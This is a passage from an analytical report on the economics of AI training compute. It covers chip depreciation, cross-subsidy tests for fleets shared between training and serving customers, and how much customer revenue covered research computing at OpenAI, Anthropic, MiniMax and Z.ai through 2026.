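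Most companies assume a server life of six years. theCUBE Research lists that figure for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, with five years for the smaller cloud company Lambda and four for Nebius. The companies lengthened their estimates between 2020 and 2024. In 2025 Amazon cut the life of some servers to five years, and Meta lengthened its estimate again.

Burry's side had a good argument at the time, because rents were collapsing. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, noted that the H100's hourly rent had fallen from more than $8 to $2.10 by December 2025, and that the older A100 rented for $1.35. It concluded that rents barely covered running costs.

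Zeoli's figures contradict that conclusion. Keeping an A100 running costs about $0.40 an hour, and in September 2026 it still rented for $1.02 to $1.58, six years after Amazon introduced it at $4.10. The rental price fell about 18% a year, slower than the 28% in Cottier and colleagues' formula. Physical wear is not much of a problem either, since operators of one academic cluster replaced fewer than 1% of A100s and H100s a year.

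Rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By July, Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reported that the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its original value. A life of two or three years now looks too short for these chips, though old chips hold their value better during a shortage, and a glut could bring prices down again.

Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "value". A company's accounts spread what it paid for a chip over its useful life. The resale price is what a buyer would pay for the chip today, and the replacement value is what the same computing would cost on new hardware. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation follows replacement value, which falls as chips improve. Resale prices can still stay high in a shortage, because buyers cannot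 get enough new chips.

Even if a chip lasts six years, it earns more in its early years than in its later ones. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 and rented out 70% of the time would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. The sum-of-years-digits method reflects this by charging 6/21 of the chip's price in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. Under this method, the invented run would use up $125 million of hardware on new chips and only $21 million on chips in their sixth year. With equal yearly charges, it would use up $73 million on either. A developer that reserves its newest chips for training should therefore expect a cost well above the equal-charge figure.

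### Dividing a cost that training shares with customers

Amortization divides a cluster's cost between training and serving customers according to time. A developer could also divide it by electricity use, or charge training more because training needs the fast network. Each method gives a different answer, and none is uniquely correct, because the two uses share some costs. If both need the same building, for example, no measurement can determine which part of it exists for training.

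Telephone companies and post offices also have to divide shared costs, and their regulators have argued for decades about how to do it. Jamison, writing for utility regulators, concludes that no single measure of cost can resolve the competing aims. Economists have had more success setting limits on a reasonable division.

Suppose a shared fleet costs $5 billion a year. A fleet only for serving customers would cost $4 billion, and one only for training would cost $2 billion. The incremental cost of training is $5 billion minus $4 billion, or $1 billion, and its stand-alone cost is $2 billion. If training is charged between $1 billion and $2 billion, customers pay the remaining $3 billion to $4 billion, and neither side pays more than it would for a separate fleet.

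The economist Gerald Faulhaber used these limits to define a cross-subsidy in his 1975 article *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises*. A service passes the incremental cost test if its revenue is at least "the change in total cost caused by not producing the service", in Haller et al.'s wording for the Swiss postal market. It passes the stand-alone cost test if its revenue is no more than it would cost to provide by itself. A service that fails the first test receives a subsidy, and one that fails the second is the source of one, as the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, explains in *Tests for assessing cross-subsidy in Australia*.

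If total revenue equals total cost, the two tests are equivalent. In the example, training pays less than $1 billion exactly when customers pay more than $4 billion. A training run has no customers of its own, so its "revenue" here means the money investors supply for it.

This gives "hidden funding" an exact meaning. Customers fund training if they pay more than serving them alone would cost. Suppose customers pay $3.6 billion for their service and investors pay $1.4 billion for training. Compared with running separate fleets, customers save $400 million and investors save $600 million, so neither group subsidizes the other. The combined $1 billion saving comes from needing less equipment in total, and a forecaster who priced the two fleets separately would miss it.

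Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, wrote that people often misunderstand and misapply these tests. They are awkward to apply to AI developers, because many of them lose money. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* notes that either test can detect a cross-subsidy, but with complications when the enterprise doesn't break even. If customers pay $3.6 billion, investors set aside $800 million for training, and the developer borrows the remaining $600 million, training receives a subsidy. That subsidy comes from the lenders rather than the customers, who still pay less than $4 billion.

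The other difficulty is that somebody had to train the model customers pay to use, so a fair estimate of the cost of serving only those customers has to include training or licensing it. Customers can therefore pay far more than the computing cost of their answers without subsidizing the next run, because part of what looks like a profit on each answer is repayment for an earlier run.

### What the correction is worth

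The same limits apply to the run on 40,000 chips. If the developer has to buy the cluster and can do nothing with it afterwards, the stand-alone cost is about $1.6 billion. If it can rent the chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour, the stand-alone cost is only $192 million, even if it has no customers and no other research, because the cloud company has found other users for the chips.

How much a forecaster would have to correct for sharing follows from this:

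| Price the forecaster used | Cost of the run | Multiple of amortized cost, for useful lives of two to six years |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost, with energy | $1.61 billion | 7 to 19 |
| Rental price | $192 million | 0.8 to 2.3 |

The real estimates show much the same pattern. GPT-4's amortized cost is a twentieth of its purchase cost and about half its rental price. For Grok 4, the amortized cost and the rental price are the same. Since the best-documented forecasts used rental prices or spread hardware costs over time, shared fleets can usually explain an error of about a factor of two in the cost of a run, not a factor of twenty.

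The correction can be larger for a company like Google that makes its own chips, or for a forecast that used short-term rates when the developer could have signed a long contract. The rental price is a ceiling only if someone will rent out a cluster of the right size for a few months, and at the very largest scale, perhaps no one will.

If the run used idle chips, the only added cost would be $10 million for electricity, about a nineteenth of the rental price. But 40,000 chips would have to be idle for more than three months, and Zeoli reports that by March 2026 cloud companies had sold out of H100s available without a contract.

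## Where a developer's computing budget goes and how much customers cover

Sharing chips usually cuts the price of a run by only about half, so the size of run a developer can afford depends largely on how much customers add to its training budget. Measuring that requires knowing how the developer divides its computing between research and customers, which few companies publish. The most detailed figures are for OpenAI in 2024.

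### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent almost $7 billion on computing in 2024, based on press reports about documents that OpenAI gave investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. But OpenAI spread its research bill over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI counted both as research compute, for a total of $5 billion.

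If OpenAI was spreading the bill over three years, the figure for research compute rises to $6 billion. The documents also relied on a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Still, the total fits what is known about OpenAI's finances. The company had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and lost a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion. The $1.8 billion for inference presumably excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

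Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a model usually comes out some months after the developer pays for its training. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of these runs. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, its training would have taken about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days. That is 185 million chip-hours, which would cost a little under $400 million at $2.12 each.

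The true figure could easily be half or twice that. The run would cost $130 million if the number of chips, the duration and the price were all at the low end of their ranges, and $1.2 billion if they were all at the high end. All three estimates are unlikely to be off in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, there is roughly an 80% chance that GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and $750 million.

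GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, was much cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $14 million to $69 million if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. OpenAI presumably made reasoning models such as o1 and o3 by further training existing models, so Epoch AI added only 1% to 30% of the original model's computing for them.

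The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, about 10% of research compute and 7% of the computing bill. GPT-4.5's run share (its cost as a fraction of the year's computing bill) was about 6%. The other $4.5 billion of research compute went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release in that period.

A run with a 6% share can occupy much more than 6% of the chips while it is under way. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so it may have had around 200,000 in the middle of 2024. A run on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have used between a fifth and a half of the fleet for several months.

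### Final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

Spending disclosures from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, help show whether OpenAI was an exception. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

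| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs as a share of it | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The research spending comes from the prospectuses, but Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and, for ordinary training, a utilization (the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves) of 15% to 35%. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values, mostly within these ranges, to see how much the result could vary.

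Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, runs at a lower utilization because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the other, so using the appendix range roughly triples the estimated cost of reinforcement learning.

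MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which cost perhaps $18 million to train, though anything from $5 million to $51 million would fit the evidence. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. That estimate is low because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high because its research figure covers only rented computing, and the company also has some equipment of its own.

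A company that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what works. That would explain why final training runs might take a high share of research computing at MiniMax, which according to Anthropic had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with such wide ranges, can't establish whether followers need fewer experiments, but they make it likely that most research computing goes to something other than final runs, at companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35.

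### Shares of money and shares of operations

These are all shares of spending, and a chip-hour costs the same whether the chip is in use or idle. Chips are idle more during research because experiments crash, researchers stop to look for mistakes, and there are gaps between jobs. During a final training run, engineers try to keep every chip busy.

Suppose that final runs reach 40% utilization and experiments 20%. If final runs take 10% of the money, their share of the operations is

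(0.10 × 40) ÷ (0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 20) = 18%

So final runs could account for nearly a fifth of OpenAI's research operations while costing a tenth of the money. A developer that moved $1 billion from experiments to a final run would get twice as many operations for that money. The difference in operations per dollar shrinks, and may reverse, if the final run includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

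The split between research and customers also depends on whether it is measured in money or in operations. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between the two, after spending almost three quarters on research in 2024. Inference usually has lower utilization than training, so if customers accounted for half of the cost, they probably accounted for less than half of the operations. Shares of cost are the right measure for working out who pays for training.

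### How much of the research bill customers pay

One way to measure the customers' contribution is to subtract the cost of serving them from what they pay, and then divide by the research bill:

coverage = (revenue − inference cost) ÷ research compute

Customers pay for their own answers plus a share of the research computing, from none of it when coverage is 0 to all of it when coverage is 1.

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Inference | Research compute | Coverage |
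|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 0.38 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 0.44 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | 0.11 |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | 0.10 |

Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' prospectuses. MiniMax's research spending is a little uncertain, because Epoch AI gives $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a December 2025 report in The Information about the company's "optimistic" projections for the year. The report put Anthropic's gross margin at 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

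Customers paid for about two fifths of the research computing at the two large developers and a tenth at the two small ones. Investors paid for the rest. OpenAI's customer-funded share would fall to 32% if its true research bill was $6 billion.

Even these figures overstate the customers' contribution, because they leave out every cost except computing. Anthropic spent another $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and other non-computing costs. Its customers' $1.8 billion surplus would not have covered that, let alone any training. Anthropic's expected loss before interest, tax and depreciation was $5.2 billion, more than its research computing bill. However, some of the staff were researchers, whom a developer that only served customers wouldn't need. Coverage is best used as a rough measure of whether customers pay for more computing than they use.

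Calculating coverage exactly requires knowing how a developer splits its computing between inference and research, but a limit can be set even for a company that publishes only its total computing bill. Coverage can be no higher than revenue divided by the bill if revenue is less than the bill, and no lower than that ratio if revenue is more. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was 54% of its computing bill, so its coverage was at most 0.54, however it split the chips.

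### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Anthropic, one such company, published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the half-year figures. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, adds the third quarter and some of the ratios. Together they show how quickly customers' payments changed relative to the computing bill.

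| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

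These accounts also support the earlier estimate for 2025. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of that year. If its fourth-quarter spending was between that of the quarters before and after, the total for the year was $6.4 billion to $7.8 billion. Epoch AI's figures of $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research add up to $6.8 billion, which is within that range. The split between inference and research is still known only second-hand.

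The compute and infrastructure line covers more than serving customers, as Sacra points out, so it doesn't give a gross margin. It excludes salaries, since Anthropic reports $1.7 billion of personnel costs for the quarter separately (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how many tokens it processed for customers, what a token costs to produce, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. An outsider would need figures like these to work out the cost of serving customers.

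One hint is the 85% margin that Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* attributes to the company. If this is the margin on serving customers, and it applied to the third quarter, then inference cost about $2.5 billion, research compute cost $7.3 billion, and coverage was about 2. If inference took half of the computing bill, coverage was 2.4. Whatever share inference took, coverage was at least 1.72, because revenue was larger than the whole bill. A year and a half earlier, customers had been paying for only half of Anthropic's computing.

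However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep part of that revenue. Over 40% of the revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, where they resell Claude to their own customers. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and lists the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost.

The cloud companies' share isn't public, but Anthropic's other expenses limit how large it could be. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. Subtracting computing, personnel and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations leaves $3.9 billion. Even if all of that went to the cloud companies, Anthropic kept $13 billion, or 1.3 times its computing bill.

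Anthropic had a quarterly operating loss of $567 million, according to unaudited results reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Excluding employees' stock-based pay and the donation charge, which Anthropic pays in shares, it made a profit of about 15% of revenue. Excluding stock-based pay is debatable, because employees who accept shares in place of cash help finance the company, much as investors do. They received $1.1 billion of their pay in shares.

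Higher prices may explain most of the ratio's fall from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments, which it describes as costing "significantly more" than its long contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the ratio would have been 2.07, almost unchanged from the second quarter.

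Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its planes and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the ratio between its revenue and its computing costs can change a lot when demand changes. In the second quarter, revenue grew 144% and computing costs grew 64%. In the third, revenue grew 47% and computing costs grew 77%. Anthropic is also starting to lease equipment directly. It spreads the cost of these leases over time instead of recording it as the capacity arrives, so later ratios will not be fully comparable with these.

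### OpenAI's losses in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, but its customers covered a smaller share of its costs than Anthropic's did a year later. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion. Most of the difference between the two losses was a change in the accounting value of securities that OpenAI had issued to investors, which has little to do with what customers paid.

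OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its revenue was 80% of that. If inference and research split the bill evenly, each took about $8.2 billion, and coverage, the share of research spending that could be met from revenue left after inference, was 0.6. Coverage would be 0.67 if inference took 40% of the bill and 0.5 if it took 60%. All three figures are higher than the 0.38 in 2024, even though OpenAI used a larger share of its computing to serve customers in 2025.

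Microsoft and SoftBank, which both own part of OpenAI, accounted for 9% of its revenue. Without the $1.2 billion they spent, coverage would be 0.46, although there is no reason to think that all of it was disguised investment. About half of OpenAI's total costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, so some of the money investors put in returns to one of them as revenue.

In 2026 OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing, roughly three times as much as the year before. Its revenue grew almost as fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put its annual run rate, which extends recent revenue over a whole year, at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. OpenAI began 2026 at about half the August rate, so its revenue for the year is likely to be well below its computing bill, even before salaries. It was therefore heading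 for another large loss, while Anthropic's customers were paying for all of Anthropic's computing.

The ratios exaggerate the contrast, because of how Anthropic counts cloud sales and because OpenAI was buying more capacity for later. The contrast still suggests that the share of computing that customers pay for varies too much between companies for one figure to correct a forecast. Treating Anthropic's third quarter as typical would greatly overstate how much computing customers had paid for in the years when the forecasts went wrong. In 2023, when Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company had far less revenue than it does now.

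### Whether customers are repaying the last run

Counting customers' payments as a source of funding for training is circular if those payments only repay the cost of earlier runs. They are then no more an outside subsidy than ticket sales are for a film studio.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests how closely revenue depends on the latest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth mainly to a period in which Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use the models less in summer and objections to how Anthropic retains data from its Fable model. Lower prices explain very little of the slowdown, since Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by $600 million, and adding that back would raise growth only from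 47% to 52%.

Customers can also leave easily. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company's filing describes much of its revenue as "not subject to long-term contractual commitments". Sacra describes companies moving work between Anthropic and OpenAI as new models come out. Still, revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when customers were supposedly unhappy with the models, so a developer that falls behind doesn't lose all its business at once.

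A developer can afford the same amount of training whether customers' payments are a subsidy or a return. A dollar of profit from GPT-4o buys as many chip-hours for the next run as a dollar from an unrelated business. But the distinction affects whether the developer would want to spend the money on training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $8 billion a year and that customers pay $10 billion more than it costs to serve them. Next year this surplus would stay at $10 billion if the developer trained new models, but fall to $4 billion if it didn't. Coverage is 1.25, so the surplus can pay for all the training. But the developer would have $2 billion left next year if it trained and $4 billion if it didn't. Training would be worthwhile only if the new models kept earning money in later years, or if the developer had other reasons for wanting them.

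If customers' payments are a return on training, they have nothing to do with shared chips, and Lohn and Musser overlooked how well large models might sell. Google and Meta fit the idea of an outside subsidy better, because search and advertising made money long before either company had a chatbot to sell.

If revenue is a return on training, it makes sense to compare it with the previous year's research spending. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. In 2025 its customers paid about $4.9 billion more than the computing cost of serving them, almost enough to cover the 2024 spending, leaving aside staff and other costs. Coverage in 2025 was only 0.6 because OpenAI had raised its spending on research compute to about $8.2 billion.

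More generally, if every dollar of research compute brings in r dollars the following year after inference costs, and the research bill grows by a factor of g each year, then

coverage = r ÷ g

For OpenAI in 2025, r was about 1 and g about 1.6. A developer that triples its research spending every year can cover it with money from customers alone only if each dollar spent on research brings in three dollars within a year. Training can therefore be a good investment and still need outside money, because the next research bill is due before the current models have earned their full return.

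Anthropic's return was higher. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its total computing bill by $14.4 billion, 3.5 times what it had spent on research compute in 2025. Other costs and the cloud companies' share have not been deducted from that $14.4 billion, and newer research also contributed to it. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, so investors had paid for far less of its growth than the size of the funding rounds suggests.

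Yet in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic sought another $56 billion to $63 billion from investors by offering about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. By then the company had signed commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing. Even at the rate they paid in the third quarter, customers would take 13 years to pay that much.

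## Moving chips between serving customers and training

A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing on order has to keep it busy, and one way is to train models on chips that customers aren't using. The type of chip seldom prevents this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and it also serves customers on H800s. It uses the same number formats for both jobs, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's own account. It is harder to find enough free chips at the same time, with fast enough links between them, for as long as the work takes.

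### What training and serving need

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, needs far more memory than inference. With the usual method, the chips store about 16 bytes per parameter, including the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is 6.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 80 H100s. Inference needs only the parameters and some memory for each customer's conversation. At one byte each, the same model's parameters fit on five H100s.

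Eighty chips would take 36 years to complete a run of 25 million chip-hours, so developers train many copies of the model at once, each on different data. After every step, which usually takes seconds, the copies have to combine their corrections, which total 800 gigabytes per copy at two bytes per parameter. Chips that hold parts of the same copy exchange data even more often, because each layer of the model needs results from the one before.

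Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centers, where each rack holds up to 72 chips that exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second. Between racks, the speed drops to 800 gigabits a second, one-eighteenth of the speed within a rack.

Each group of chips can run inference independently. To produce a token, a group has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can share each read among all the customers it is serving at once. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a single eight-chip server may not have enough memory to serve the number of customers needed to make a large model profitable. A dozen servers can be enough. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s. A developer can put groups of that size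 in many places, and if one fails, the others keep running.

Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work, because the model's attempts at a problem are inference and the corrections that follow are training. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, calls reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript of a podcast interview. The sandbox is an isolated computer system where the model can try things out.

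Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but generation uses chips less efficiently because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. If generation reaches 5% of a chip's peak speed and training reaches 30%, each token takes 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 units of chip time to generate and 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 to train on, so two thirds of the chip-hours go to generation. If the developer trains on only half of the attempts, generation's share rises to 80%. These speeds are invented, but the first case gives reinforcement learning an overall utilization of 13%, within the 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assumed.

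Chips that normally serve customers could therefore supply most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. They would need a new copy of the parameters from time to time. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that means sending 400 gigabytes, which takes 11 minutes over a connection of 5 gigabits a second. Such a delay after every step would make pretraining far too slow, but it is tolerable in reinforcement learning if the chips can keep generating with a slightly outdated model until the new one arrives. Rao also mentions that reinforcement learning needs ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

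### Chips that customers leave idle

At night, when customer demand is lower, DeepSeek moves some of its servers to research and training. Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025, it served customers with an average of 226.75 eight-chip servers and a peak of 278. That left an average of 410 chips free compared with the peak, or 9,840 chip-hours a day. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting that much computing would cost about $20,000 a day, or $7 million a year.

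DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Running around the clock, those chips provide 49,152 chip-hours a day, five times as many as were free during the quiet hours. A run that took two months on that cluster would take ten months on the spare capacity. The spare-capacity figure comes from a single day, soon after DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had made the company famous, so demand may have been unusual.

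The gap between peak and average demand limits how much a developer can save by sharing chips between serving customers and training. Suppose serving customers takes 100 units of computing at the busiest time and 80 on average. A developer with 100 units then has an average of 20 to spare for training. Separate fleets would need 100 units for customers and 20 for training, so sharing saves 20 out of 120, or a sixth. DeepSeek's figures imply almost the same saving, 16%.

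A developer that trains more doesn't save more, because customers still leave only 20 units free. Once training needs at least that much,

saving = (peak − average) ÷ (peak + training)

where each term is an amount of computing, and "training" covers all research work.

| Computing for training | Separate fleets | Shared fleet | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 100 | 17% |
| 80 | 180 | 160 | 11% |
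| 240 | 340 | 320 | 6% |

OpenAI's even split between customers and research in 2025 resembles the second row. In 2024, when nearly three quarters of its computing went to research, it was closer to the third. If its demand varied as much as in this example, sharing by time of day would have saved it 6% to 11% of its chips.

Sharing chips this way depends on training being able to grow and shrink with the capacity customers leave unused. Experiments and synthetic data generation can nearly do this, because a developer can divide them into many separate jobs. A synchronized pretraining run is less flexible. Suppose customers need 100 units of capacity for twelve hours a day and 60 for the other twelve. A fleet of 100 has no spare capacity during the busier hours, so it can't support a run that needs 20 units all day and cannot pause. The developer has to buy 20 more units, as it would with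 separate fleets.

If the run can save its state every morning and resume in the evening, it can use 40 units for half the day. It finishes no sooner than it would on 20 dedicated units, and each hour spent stopping and restarting reduces the night's work by 8%.

Training on the free chips also requires a fast network, which serving customers may not. Cottier and colleagues put the network at 19% of a cluster's price, so a chip without it costs 81% as much. If serving needed none of that network (large models do need some), separate fleets would cost 100 × 0.81 + 20 = 101. A shared fleet with the fast network everywhere would cost 100, so sharing would save only about 1%. If the developer gave the fast network only to the 40 units that are free at night, the shared fleet would cost 60 × 0.81 + 40 = 89, which is 12% less than separate fleets.

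### Clusters that train first and serve later

A developer can also finish a training run without interruption and then use the cluster to serve customers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described such a plan for Fairwater to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Microsoft wants to be able to combine the chips at several sites for one large training job, and expects to use them later to generate data and serve customers.

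In the same interview, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said the company had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. At that pace, a two-year-old cluster has a tenth of the capacity of the newest one. If servers last six years, as Microsoft assumes, the older cluster has four years left, and customers or smaller research jobs have to fill that time.

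The same growth limits how much retired training clusters can do for customers. If each cluster is ten times as large as the one before it, all the old ones together are a ninth the size of the newest. A developer whose customers need as much computing as its research does can't serve them from old clusters alone. It has to switch the newest cluster to serving customers soon after a run ends, or buy chips for them from the start.

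Location is another limit. Nadella pointed out that European rules can prevent Microsoft from sending a customer's request to Texas and back, even if the customer doesn't mind waiting. Microsoft had to set up what it calls an EU Data Boundary for this reason. A giant cluster in one American state therefore can't serve all of a global company's customers. Distance matters less than it used to, because a slow connection adds almost nothing to the time an AI agent needs for an hour-long task.

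Nadella also worried about building too much for one generation of chips or one kind of model. New chips need different cooling and more power per rack, and a breakthrough in model design could make a carefully planned network useless. Microsoft changed its building plans partly for this reason, and gave up some sites it had intended to lease.

### Reassigning parts of the fleet

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. According to Rao, it can use all three kinds to develop models, run Claude for its own employees, and serve customers. That took several years of software work, including on Anthropic's own compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip. Rao said that a year or two earlier, the company would have found it harder to put a sudden delivery of mixed hardware to use.

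Anthropic's teams meet to discuss what each would do with more computing, and the company can reallocate chips at fairly short notice. But Rao described a minimum for model development "that we will not go below", even when this makes it harder to serve customers. Some chips also go to employees' use of Claude, although Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by using that capacity to serve customers.

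Because of this minimum, part of Anthropic's training is much like the run that cannot pause. If training always keeps 20 units and customers need 100 at peak, the developer needs 120 units, and sharing by time of day saves nothing on those 20. A developer can reduce the total by lowering the peak. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic capped customers' usage at busy times. It also cites one unnamed source who said that the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If so, Anthropic cuts back both customer usage and training at peak times, though only partly.

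Microsoft has made the broadest statements about moving capacity between uses. Microsoft (2025) told investors in October that it was building a "fungible fleet", one with interchangeable parts, for everything from pretraining to inference. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said the fleet could serve any customer and any purpose.

On the next quarterly call, Microsoft described less flexibility. Hood said the company allocated new chips first to its own products, such as Copilot, and then to research, with the remainder going to Azure, its cloud service. She described these as long-term decisions. Many of the AI chips Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and some of its largest customers had contracts covering all of it. If OpenAI holds such a contract, it may be able to switch the chips between training and serving, but Microsoft can't simply take them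 back when its own needs change.

A year after the first call, in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella told investors "we have one pool" and said that Microsoft allocated it according to demand. Hood gave a recent example in which engineers got more work out of the company's AI chips and Microsoft gave the extra capacity to customers of Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Microsoft did reallocate capacity within a quarter, but that capacity came from greater efficiency and went to customers, so the example is weak evidence that Microsoft can take chips from customers for a training run.

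Both companies have a reason to stress flexibility, since investors worry about paying for chips that end up idle. Their accounts are good evidence that chips can be moved between serving customers and training, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. Customers at both companies wanted more computing than was available, so moving a chip to training would have had an incremental cost well above that of its electricity.

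### One run across several sites

A large fleet occupies many sites, so a run that must stay in one building can use only a small part of it. Developers have been loosening that restriction since at least 2023. According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. Each group of 4,096 chips held its own copy of the model, and the groups combined their corrections over the links between sites. OpenAI later used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

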